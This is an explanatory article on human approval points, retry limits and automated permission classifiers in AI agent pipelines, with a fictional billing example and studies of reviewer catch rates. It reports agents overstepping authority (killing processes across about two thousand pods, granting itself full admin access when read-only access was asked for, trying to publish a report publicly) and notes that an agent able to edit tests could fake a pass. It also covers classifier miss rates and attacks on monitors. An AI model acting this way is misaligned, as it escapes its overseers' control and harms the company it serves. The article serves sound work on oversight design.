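# Human decision points and limits on self-correction in semi-autonomous agent pipelines

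## How an agent pipeline checks, corrects and asks

An agent pipeline is a fixed sequence of stages that takes an AI agent's work from the first request to the final action. In some stages the agent does the work, and in others an automatic test accepts or rejects the result. The pipeline is semi-autonomous because at a few points the run stops until a person decides whether it may continue. Organisations build these pipelines for tasks like repairing code, tracking invoices and answering customers, which vary too much for ordinary software and could do too much damage if left to a language model alone.

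### Agents, tool calls and pipelines

An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to generate more. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent's model chooses the next step, detects when the job is complete, and can halt and hand control back to the user. By this definition, a simple chatbot is not an agent, nor is a program that uses a model to classify a customer's review as friendly or not, because the model doesn't control the order of the work in either case.

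A model on its own can only produce text. It does everything else through tools, which are operations such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email that ordinary software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The developer's software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools.

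Suppose an agent has edited some billing code and needs to check whether the edit works. It cannot run the code itself, so it outputs a request for a tool called "run tests" with the argument "billing". The company's software runs the tests and returns a line such as "38 passed, 2 failed".

Most restraints on an agent depend on the time between its request and the operation, when the software can refuse the call or hold it until a person responds. But for a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's software usually sees the request only once the result exists. A company that wants control over those calls has to decide beforehand whether to enable the tool at all.

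Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow paths a programmer wrote in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Workflows are predictable. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, but they cost more and their errors can compound. A *pipeline* combines the two by having a programmer fix the stages and their order while the agent chooses how to work within a stage. For example, an agent repairing billing code may open any file while looking for the fault, but it cannot deploy the repair before the tests have run, because the pipeline has no path that allows it.

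### The running example

A fictional company bills its subscribers monthly. Customers who changed plans mid-month have received invoices for the full price of both plans. A support worker files a fault report, and an agent handles it in eight steps. All figures about the company are illustrative.

| Step | What it changes | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the fault report | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
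| 2. Write a plan for the repair | A document | Yes, by discarding the plan |
| 3. Edit the code | The agent's own copy of the billing code | Yes, by discarding the copy |
| 4. Run the tests | A test system with made-up customers | Yes, provided the tests cannot reach live systems |
| 5. Propose the change | A pull request: a request to merge the edit into the company's shared code | Yes, by closing the request |
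| 6. Alter a database table | The amounts stored for past invoices | Only if someone saved the old amounts first, and only until other software acts on the new ones |
| 7. Deploy (put the new code into service) | The program that bills every customer | In part: the old version can return, but invoices already sent stay sent |
| 8. Email the affected customers | What the customers have read | No |

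An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can fully undo from inside the pipeline. Step 8 is a clear example, because a second email can correct the first but cannot remove it. Whether step 6 is irreversible depends on whether someone copied the table before running the command. In step 7, restoring the old program takes minutes and looks like a complete reversal, but it does nothing about the invoices sent in the meantime, which is why the definition includes the word "fully".

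Designers can often shrink the irreversible part of a step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) contrasts a workflow that saves a model's reply as a draft in Gmail with one that sends the reply directly. Only the first leaves a person in control of what goes out. The billing company can split step 8 in the same way, so that the agent writes 3,000 drafts, which anybody may delete, and sending them becomes a separate step.

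### The loop of producing, checking, correcting and escalating

Steps 3 and 4 contain the loop that is central to this subject. The agent edits the code, and the pipeline then runs a *check*, an automatic test that accepts or rejects a stage's output. Here the check computes invoices for forty made-up customers and compares them with the correct totals. Other kinds of check are possible when no program can compute the right answer. Anthropic describes a loop in which one model call produces a response and another evaluates it. The company could use such a loop to test whether the customer email clearly admits the mistake.

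Two of the forty totals come out wrong. The pipeline returns the failure message to the agent, which edits its code again. This is *self-correction*, the agent's attempt to repair its own output after that output fails a check. The message shows that customer 17 owes 42 dollars but the code charged her 61, which the agent might not have found by rereading its own work. Anthropic calls this kind of information "ground truth" and considers it crucial that agents get it at each step.

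This kind of loop can run for a long time, so the designer sets a *retry limit*, the maximum number of self-correction attempts before the run stops or goes to a person. With a limit of three, the agent can attempt three repairs after the first rejection, so the check runs at most four times. If the fourth check still finds a wrong total, the pipeline hands the case to an engineer, which is called *escalation*.

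Exhausted retries are one of several triggers for sending a case to a person. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells the project-tracking software Jira, also lists missing context, a change above a set size, and any action that crosses a policy boundary. It advises against relying on the agent to judge its own confidence. For the billing agent, the rules might send the case to a person when the fault report names no customer or the edit touches more than 500 lines, regardless of how the agent rates its repair.

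A *decision point* is a place where the run stops, even if all has gone well, until a person approves, edits, rejects or sends back the work. Escalation, by contrast, happens when something has gone wrong. The billing pipeline has a decision point before the emails go out. The head of support can release the drafts, reword them, cancel the mailing, or return the drafts to the agent with a comment.

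A pipeline also needs a rule for when people don't answer. Tang and colleagues describe a publishing workflow that requests approval by Slack message or email. Approved text goes out, rejected text goes to a branch for rejections, and a request that times out goes to a manager. Without the timeout rule, the billing company's 3,000 drafts would wait until an absent reviewer returned, or would be sent without review if the programmer had treated silence as consent.

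Some outside actions need no decision point. Tang and colleagues classify workflows by the route a model's output takes to the outside world, which can be direct, through a condition or validator in the software, or through a person. The billing pipeline uses all three routes. The agent's note that it has started work appears on the fault report at once, the pull request opens only if the tests pass, and the emails wait for the head of support's approval.

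### How checks and reviewers go wrong

Suppose all forty made-up customers pay monthly, and the agent's repair works for them but not for customers who pay yearly. The check will still accept the repair. Faulty work that a check accepts is a *false pass*, and from inside the pipeline it looks the same as success. The problem is worse if the agent can write to the test files, because it can then change the expected totals to match its code.

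A *held-out check* is one whose contents the agent can neither read nor change. The company could store 200 past invoices that an accountant has verified by hand where none of the agent's tools can reach them, and run the repaired code on them after it passes the ordinary tests. The agent then cannot fit its code to those particular invoices or weaken the test by changing them.

Checks can also test the wrong property. Tang and colleagues examine a workflow in which a model extracts the vendor and the amounts from scanned invoices. Code then repairs the format of the model's output, normalises the numbers, looks for duplicates and compares the entry with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person. They point out that these steps mainly deal with output that is malformed, inconsistent, duplicated or ambiguous. The steps do not establish that the amount matches the one printed on the invoice,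 so a wrong number could pass if it is well-formed and unique.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer does, whether the reviewer is a person or a program:

catch rate = wrong or dangerous actions stopped ÷ all wrong or dangerous actions

false alarm rate = acceptable actions stopped ÷ all acceptable actions

Suppose 10 of 200 proposed changes to the billing database would store wrong amounts. A reviewer stops 7 of those 10, a *catch rate* of 70%, and 19 of the 190 correct changes, a *false alarm rate* of 10%. Even with these reasonable rates, 19 of her 26 stops are mistakes, because correct changes are much more common than faulty ones. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a reviewer who approves everything has a false alarm rate of zero but catches no faulty changes.

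### Four decisions for the designer

The builder of the billing pipeline must choose where the pipeline stops for a person, how often the agent may retry, which tools the agent may use while retrying, and what the person sees before deciding.

Stopping for human approval before all eight steps might protect the company less than stopping before two of them, because each stop takes time and attention and people approve almost every request they receive. Allowing many retries costs less than an engineer's time, but the gains from repeated repair fall off quickly, and each further attempt is another chance to produce a false pass.

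A *tool permission* is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that sets which operations the agent may carry out and on what. The billing agent may read the whole code base but write only to its own copy, and it has no access to the live database until step 6. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has three kinds of rule: "allow" lets a tool run without approval, "ask" makes the software prompt a person first, and "deny" blocks the tool. The software checks for a matching deny rule first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. A broad permission to use the database therefore cannot override a narrow ban on deleting tables. Anthropic also warns that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. An instruction to leave the test files alone is therefore not a tool permission.

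An "ask" rule in an agent's permissions is a small decision point, so permissions and decision points are easy to confuse. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin separate them with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Limits on what the agent can touch must hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. For the billing agent, a block on the live database during steps 3 and 4 holds even when nobody is on duty, while the effectiveness of an approval prompt depends on the person who reads it.

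The *evidence file* is the material a person receives at a decision point. Before step 6, it might contain the fault report, the exact command that will alter the table, a sample of invoices with old and new amounts side by side, the results of the held-out check, and a statement of whether a copy of the old amounts exists. If the file held only the agent's summary ("fixed double billing, all tests pass"), the reviewer would have only the agent's word to judge the work by.

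### Approving, watching and inspecting afterwards

Atlassian describes decision points as one of three ways to involve a person, using labels common in the field. With a *human in the loop*, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or correct it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts while a person watches in real time and may interrupt. With a *human out of the loop*, a slightly misleading label, nobody watches while the agent acts, but people inspect logs or samples afterwards. Atlassian recommends approval for high-risk or irreversible work, real-time monitoring for repeatable work whose mistakes are recoverable, and inspection afterwards for low-risk work that is easy to reverse.

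The billing pipeline can use a different kind of human oversight at each step. Edits to the agent's own copy of the code need only an occasional check afterwards. An engineer can monitor deployment as it happens if the company releases the new program to one customer in a hundred and allows an hour to halt it before the rest receive it. Monitoring doesn't work for the mailing, because 3,000 emails may go out within a minute, before anyone can notice a wrong amount and stop them. Monitoring protects only when the person can act faster than the harm spreads, and checking afterwards protects only if errors can still be repaired once they are found.

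These arrangements are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms under water, and how that control depends on the degree of automation. It focused on supervisory control, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. Its ten-level scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the person. In the middle of the scale, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next level it gives the person time to stop it, and at the level after that it acts and then reports. A single scale can't adequately describe a system that is highly automatic in one respect and hardly at all in another, so *A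 model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For example, the billing agent can read the fault report and trace the cause with nobody watching, and propose a repair that an engineer may edit, but it cannot send any email until the head of support agrees.

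## How much human approval catches

A stop for approval protects the billing company only if the reviewer refuses dangerous requests, so the designer needs to estimate the reviewer's catch rate before deciding where the run should stop. Ordinary records aren't enough for this, because they show which requests the reviewer refused but not how many of the approved ones were dangerous. An experimenter can estimate the rate by planting requests she knows to be dangerous and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

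### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a practice environment, where the software asked their permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

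The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses a language model to allow or block each action in place of the user. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%.

Testers blocked 143 commands. The classifier also blocked 137 of these and allowed the other 6. It blocked another 800 that a tester had approved. From these counts, one can calculate how different arrangements would have performed.

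| Who can stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester alone | 143 |
| The classifier alone | 937 |
| Either of them | 943 |
| The classifier, but the tester can overrule it | 137 |

Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands, roughly 5% of the 116 the classifier missed. At their 13.6% catch rate, the testers would have stopped about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. How much a person adds to an automatic reviewer depends on their catch rate for what it lets through.

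If the testers could have overruled the classifier's blocks and had made the same decisions, 800 of its 937 catches would have gone through. That number is probably too high, since people may look harder at a command when they know a program has flagged it.

Testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even fresh testers missed about five commands in six, so rest breaks could have prevented only a small share of the misses.

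The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic makes the classifier, and it published the result to justify turning auto mode on by default from 14 August 2026. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, whereas an engineer guarding her own company's billing database has more to lose from a bad approval and knows what a normal command looks like there. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

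The one dangerous prompt came among routine ones, so the testers had good reason to expect the next request to be harmless. This is a strength of the design, because real work is similar. But the commands were "clearly dangerous", so the result is little evidence of how well people catch subtle errors, such as a wrong amount in an invoice table. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for either side, or whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point in the session. If it did not, some of the decline could come from differences between the testers who got past 50 prompts and those who didn't.

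The experiment is good evidence that people who click through command prompts catch very little. It did not test reviewers who get one request an hour, with its likely effects laid out.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

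When danger is rare, a reviewer's approval rate carries almost no information about how much the reviewer catches. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and that two reviewers each approve 970. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 acceptable ones. The second refuses 30 acceptable requests and approves every dangerous one. Both have approval rates of 97% and similar false alarm rates (2% and 3%), but their catch rates are 100% and zero.

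Automatic reviewers also have high approval rates, which boredom can't explain. Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent Codex, approves around 99% of the actions that reach it. OpenAI uses this rate only to judge how much the reviewer obstructs work. To assess safety, it tests Auto-review on existing and synthetic sets of dangerous actions, because such actions are too rare in its internal traffic.

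Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are better evidence of inattention. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter such as Python, and an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The same users who accept 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can say no when they have something to judge.

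*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents. Of these, 105 involve a failure of user review, and in 80 the user had allowed all actions without prompts. Users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Too many approval requests can lead users to remove a decision point completely, which is worse than having a tired reviewer.

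A run of approvals also should not become a standing permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. Participants reported that their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that a permission system should not treat it as a stable preference.

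### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with the auto mode classifier in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one. The model rated the severity of harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

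The comparison is observational because users chose their own mode, and their choice probably depends on the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and then verifies each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm even where people review well, because a mistake in those sessions does more damage.

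Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If a block by the classifier makes the safety pipeline more likely to flag a session, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened, and that alone would make its rate of harm look low. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reviewer.

### How the classifier decides

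Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and it may also edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps the old text. Shell commands, web requests and operations outside the folder go to the classifier.

According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier's first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons step by step about the same material and decides whether to uphold the block.

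Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, which makes the system bearable to use, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

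The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a vague request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The same problem could arise at step 6 of the running example if a billing engineer tells the agent to "fix the March invoices", because her words might seem to cover changing every invoice in the table.

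*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested for this weakness, using 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the scope or risk of the action is left open. In response, the agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the gap arose because the fixed rules keep edits inside the project folder from reaching the classifier, and over a third of the actions were such edits. For example, when the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents tended to edit the underlying state files instead. But even among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones, and its false alarm rate rose to 31.9%. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases.

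Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is unclear whether the stronger version would do better on ambiguous requests, and this matters to anyone who wants to rely on the 89%.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. Given the human testers' catch rate of 13.6%, this advice makes sense only if users review differently from the testers, with few enough requests that they can read each one and find out what it would do.

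### Why people miss dangerous requests

Research on human attention offers several explanations for the testers' results. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, could keep catches low from the first prompt. *Habituation*, the loss of attention to a repeated signal, would produce a decline over a session like the fall from 17% to 5%, and studies of security warnings have found it repeatedly. *Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, also tends to weaken over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews older work showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as developers are when they answer prompts in the middle of a project.

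Some misses occur because the approval prompt leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found this problem in 31 of its 290 reports. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, and reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal the danger. Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these misses from those caused by inattention.

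Independent studies from 2026 report very different catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false alarm rate of about 6%.

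People in this study caught more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and the whole set took them less than two and a half minutes. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so a suspicious reader soon found something to refuse. The seven actions were also unrequested rather than clearly dangerous. Participants stopped 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have welcomed. Because a reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on the action, a single average can hide large differences.

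Yan's second group had 44 participants. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and left the other ten for the participants to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. They stopped no larger a share than the people who had faced all 18 prompts, so in a session this short, reducing the number of requests did not by itself improve the decisions.

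In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The participants were trying to finish their tasks, not answering approval prompts, and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. The figure therefore applies better to someone working alongside an agent than to a reviewer at a decision point.

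Expertise and good intentions don't seem to solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who didn't). These answers are self-reported, and heavy users may hear of more incidents, though the association held after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

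Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line records of what changed) less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. For the billing company, this suggests that an engineer who carefully reads the repaired code at step 5 may still approve the database command at step 6 after only a glance, unless the pipeline gives her something concrete to compare.

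### The daily load in the billing pipeline

Suppose the billing agent handles 12 fault reports a day and asks permission for every command and file change, which comes to 40 requests per repair. A single engineer would receive 480 requests a day. These and the other company figures below are illustrative.

The participants in Yan's study who approved every action needed 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, the engineer gets through her 480 requests in a little over an hour. If she takes two minutes to work out what each command would do to the billing system, the same requests need 16 hours, so she can clear the queue only by leaving most of them unread.

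To estimate what she would catch, take the rates of Anthropic's testers, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest, and assume that dangerous requests are spread evenly over the day:

(50 × 0.17 + 430 × 0.05) ÷ 480 ≈ 6%

If a pause between repairs fully restored her attention, she might keep catching about 17% of dangerous requests all day. Either way, at least four in five would go through. At the 6% false alarm rate from Yan's study, she would also stop nearly 30 acceptable requests a day, and each time the agent would redo work that was fine. At the classifier's 0.4% rate, about two acceptable requests a day would be stopped.

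More approval can even make the pipeline less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a program that sorts 125 agent actions, allowing some and sending the rest to a person who tires. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the number the person can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests, catches 60% after 45 and never falls below 20%. When the program sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% did. Past that point, the extra requests tired the reviewer by more than they helped.

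The shape of the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and Turan says the model still needs a study with real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far from true of Anthropic's testers, who began at 17%. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a harmless request makes the reviewer worse at judging later ones, even when they answer it correctly.

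The company can make a first estimate of a reviewer's capacity by dividing the time she actually has by the time a proper decision takes. An engineer who has 90 minutes a day for reviews and needs 5 minutes to check a database change can handle 18 requests a day. If the pipeline stops only before the database command and before the mailing, 12 repairs produce 12 requests for her and 12 for the head of support, which is an hour's work each and leaves both with some time to spare.

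This sum gives the maximum number of requests the engineer can review, but it doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. None of the studies above tested a reviewer with five minutes per request and full evidence, so the company should not assume a high catch rate until it has planted some faults and counted how many are caught. It should also plan for days when there are too many requests. If a faulty release brings in 30 reports at once, the engineer needs 150 minutes for reviews and has 90. Twelve of the database changes then have to wait until the next day or go to a second engineer, because reviewing all 30 in 90 minutes would leave only three minutes for each decision instead of the five it needs.

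## Choosing which steps need a person's decision

An engineer who has time for 18 careful decisions a day cannot review every command the billing agent tries to run, so the company has to choose which actions need the engineer's decision. It can start by listing everything the agent could do, and then handle most of those actions without a person's decision.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should be based on the agent's tools and passwords, which determine what it can do, rather than on the billing pipeline's eight intended steps. A tool that runs shell commands, for example, can also stop other programs or upload data. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The auto mode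 classifier flagged the commands before they ran, but a list of the session's intended steps would probably not have included them.

The designer then rates each action on four points.

*Reversibility* is the first criterion. Anthropic's scale for grading harm in real sessions ran from fully reversible actions inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, to irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The designer should rate actions at the volume in which they will happen, since an error that is a nuisance in one email becomes an incident in 3,000.

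*Reach* is whether the action affects anything outside the agent's workspace. The same command can differ in reach between uses. A command that routinely sends code to the team's private repository would leak it if the repository were public, so Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The billing company's list needs separate entries for "email a colleague" and "email the customers" for the same reason.

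*Authorisation* is whether the user asked for this action, and it is separate from how harmful the action is. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which was far more access than the user had authorised. A fault report that says "customers are paying twice" authorises a repair to the code, but not clearly a change to the amounts stored for past invoices.

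*Checkability* is whether a program can judge the result. A program can compare an invoice total with a known answer, but it cannot decide whether the company owes an apology to customers who have already left.

With these ratings, rules can settle the clear cases. The agent may edit its own copy of the code freely. Some other actions are never acceptable, and a rule should block them whatever the agent's reasons. For example, auto mode blocks the agent from sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

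A classifier suits actions whose danger depends on the context, provided the company can tolerate the harm from those it misses. The candidates for a decision point are the remaining actions, those that the company cannot fully undo, that reach outside the workspace, and that no check can settle.

Usually, few steps need a person's decision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and about half came from software engineering, where most work is easy to undo. The share is higher in the billing pipeline. If the agent makes 480 requests a day and 24 are database changes or mailings, 5% of its requests may need a person's decision.

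The designer also needs a plan for when a rule or classifier keeps blocking the agent. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, advises teams to decide beforehand whom to notify when a boundary fails, how to pause the agent's access, and how to tighten the boundary before work resumes.

### When a stop pays for itself

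A candidate should become a decision point only if stopping there prevents more loss than it causes. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without a stop, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a fraction c of wrong actions reduces it to p × (1 − c) × L, so the stop prevents an expected loss of p × c × L.

Against this, every request costs r in review time and delay. The reviewer also rejects some correct actions. If f is the false alarm rate and w the cost of one wrong rejection, these add an average of (1 − p) × f × w per request. The stop pays when

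p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × w

Suppose 1% of the agent's database commands would store wrong amounts, and each error would cost the billing company $20,000 in refunds and support work. A review costs $40, and the reviewer never rejects a correct command. All the company's figures, here and below, are illustrative.

| Catch rate | Expected saving per request | Saving minus the $40 review |
|---|---|---|
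| 13.6% | $27 | −$13 |
| 20% | $40 | $0 |
| 60% | $120 | $80 |

The first catch rate is from Anthropic's testers, and the last is close to that of participants in Yan's study. Stopping before the same command therefore loses money with the first group of reviewers and is well worth its cost with the second. A company in the first row should try to improve the review before removing the stop. If better evidence raised the catch rate to 60% but doubled the cost of a review to $80, the stop would still gain $40 per request.

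False alarms raise the catch rate a reviewer needs to break even. With a false alarm rate of 6% and a cost of $200 for each wrong rejection, the stop costs about $52 instead of $40, and the reviewer must catch 26% of errors to break even.

The formula also shows why the agent's ordinary edits need no approval. Even if 30% of them are wrong, each mistake may waste only $5 of computing time before the tests reveal it, so a perfect reviewer would save only $1.50 per edit on average.

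The inputs are hard to measure. p should be the error rate among commands that pass the automatic checks, and c should be the catch rate for those remaining errors, which may be harder to see than the ones the checks removed. A clean record is weak evidence when errors are rare. For example, a hundred past commands without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of 3%. Trying a range of values is more useful than arguing over one. With a catch rate of 60%, the saving is $36 if 0.3% of commands are wrong and $360 if 3% are, so the stop is worth having almost anywhere in that range.

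The formula leaves out the attention each request takes from the others, so a stop that passes the test by a few dollars may not be worth adding. It also uses the average loss, but if one mistake could put the company out of business, its owners will reasonably pay more than that to prevent it, or forbid the action.

### Stopping at the plan or at the action

GitLab argues that the most valuable checkpoint is usually the plan. By the time the agent has written code, it has settled on an approach, a scope and a set of assumptions. Code review can find implementation mistakes but rarely reverses a bad plan. GitLab is a vendor and provides no data for this advice, but the cost formula gives it some support. Wrongly rejecting a plan wastes little work because nobody has built anything yet, and one decision about a plan can replace many decisions about individual commands.

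It is tempting to conclude from the rejection rates of Claude Code users, 39% for plans and 3% for single permission requests, that people judge plans better than commands. The two figures don't show that. Imagine a reviewer who stops 90% of whatever is wrong and 2% of whatever is right. If 42% of plans and 1.1% of commands are wrong, the reviewer rejects

plans: 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.02 ≈ 39%

commands: 0.011 × 0.90 + 0.989 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

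Equally good judgement can produce both rates, and so can worse judgement of plans, if enough of the rejected plans were fine. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users accepted. Many rejections may reflect taste, since two engineers can reasonably prefer different repairs.

The 39% does show that the stop often changes what the agent does next, so the plan is a good place to collect knowledge that only a person has. In the billing pipeline, the engineer who reads the plan can add that the repair must also work for customers who pay yearly. The pipeline can then test for this, and a faulty repair that would have been a false pass fails the check.

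Approval of a plan doesn't cover what the agent does if the plan fails. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer would have been right to approve a plan that mentioned only the internal drive. The danger came from the attempt to publish the report publicly, which the classifier denied.

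For the same reason, the billing engineer's approval of "correct the affected invoices" should not authorise the database command at step 6. The command hasn't been written when she reads the plan, and it may change invoices she didn't have in mind. The plan stop can replace separate approvals for the reversible steps between the plan and an irreversible action, but the irreversible action needs its own approval.

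### Stops that the agent requests

The stops described so far happen at the same places in every run, but an agent can also stop to ask for help when it is unsure. Anthropic studied agent autonomy in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that on complex tasks the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

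Claude's reasons for these pauses differ from those for a fixed stop. It paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get missing credentials or access in 12%. It asked for approval before an action in only 11%. Claude therefore paused mostly to get information or a preference, and rarely to guard against harm.

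Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study does not record pauses that should have happened but did not. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In at least some of those cases, the agent had presumably carried on without noticing that it lacked something.

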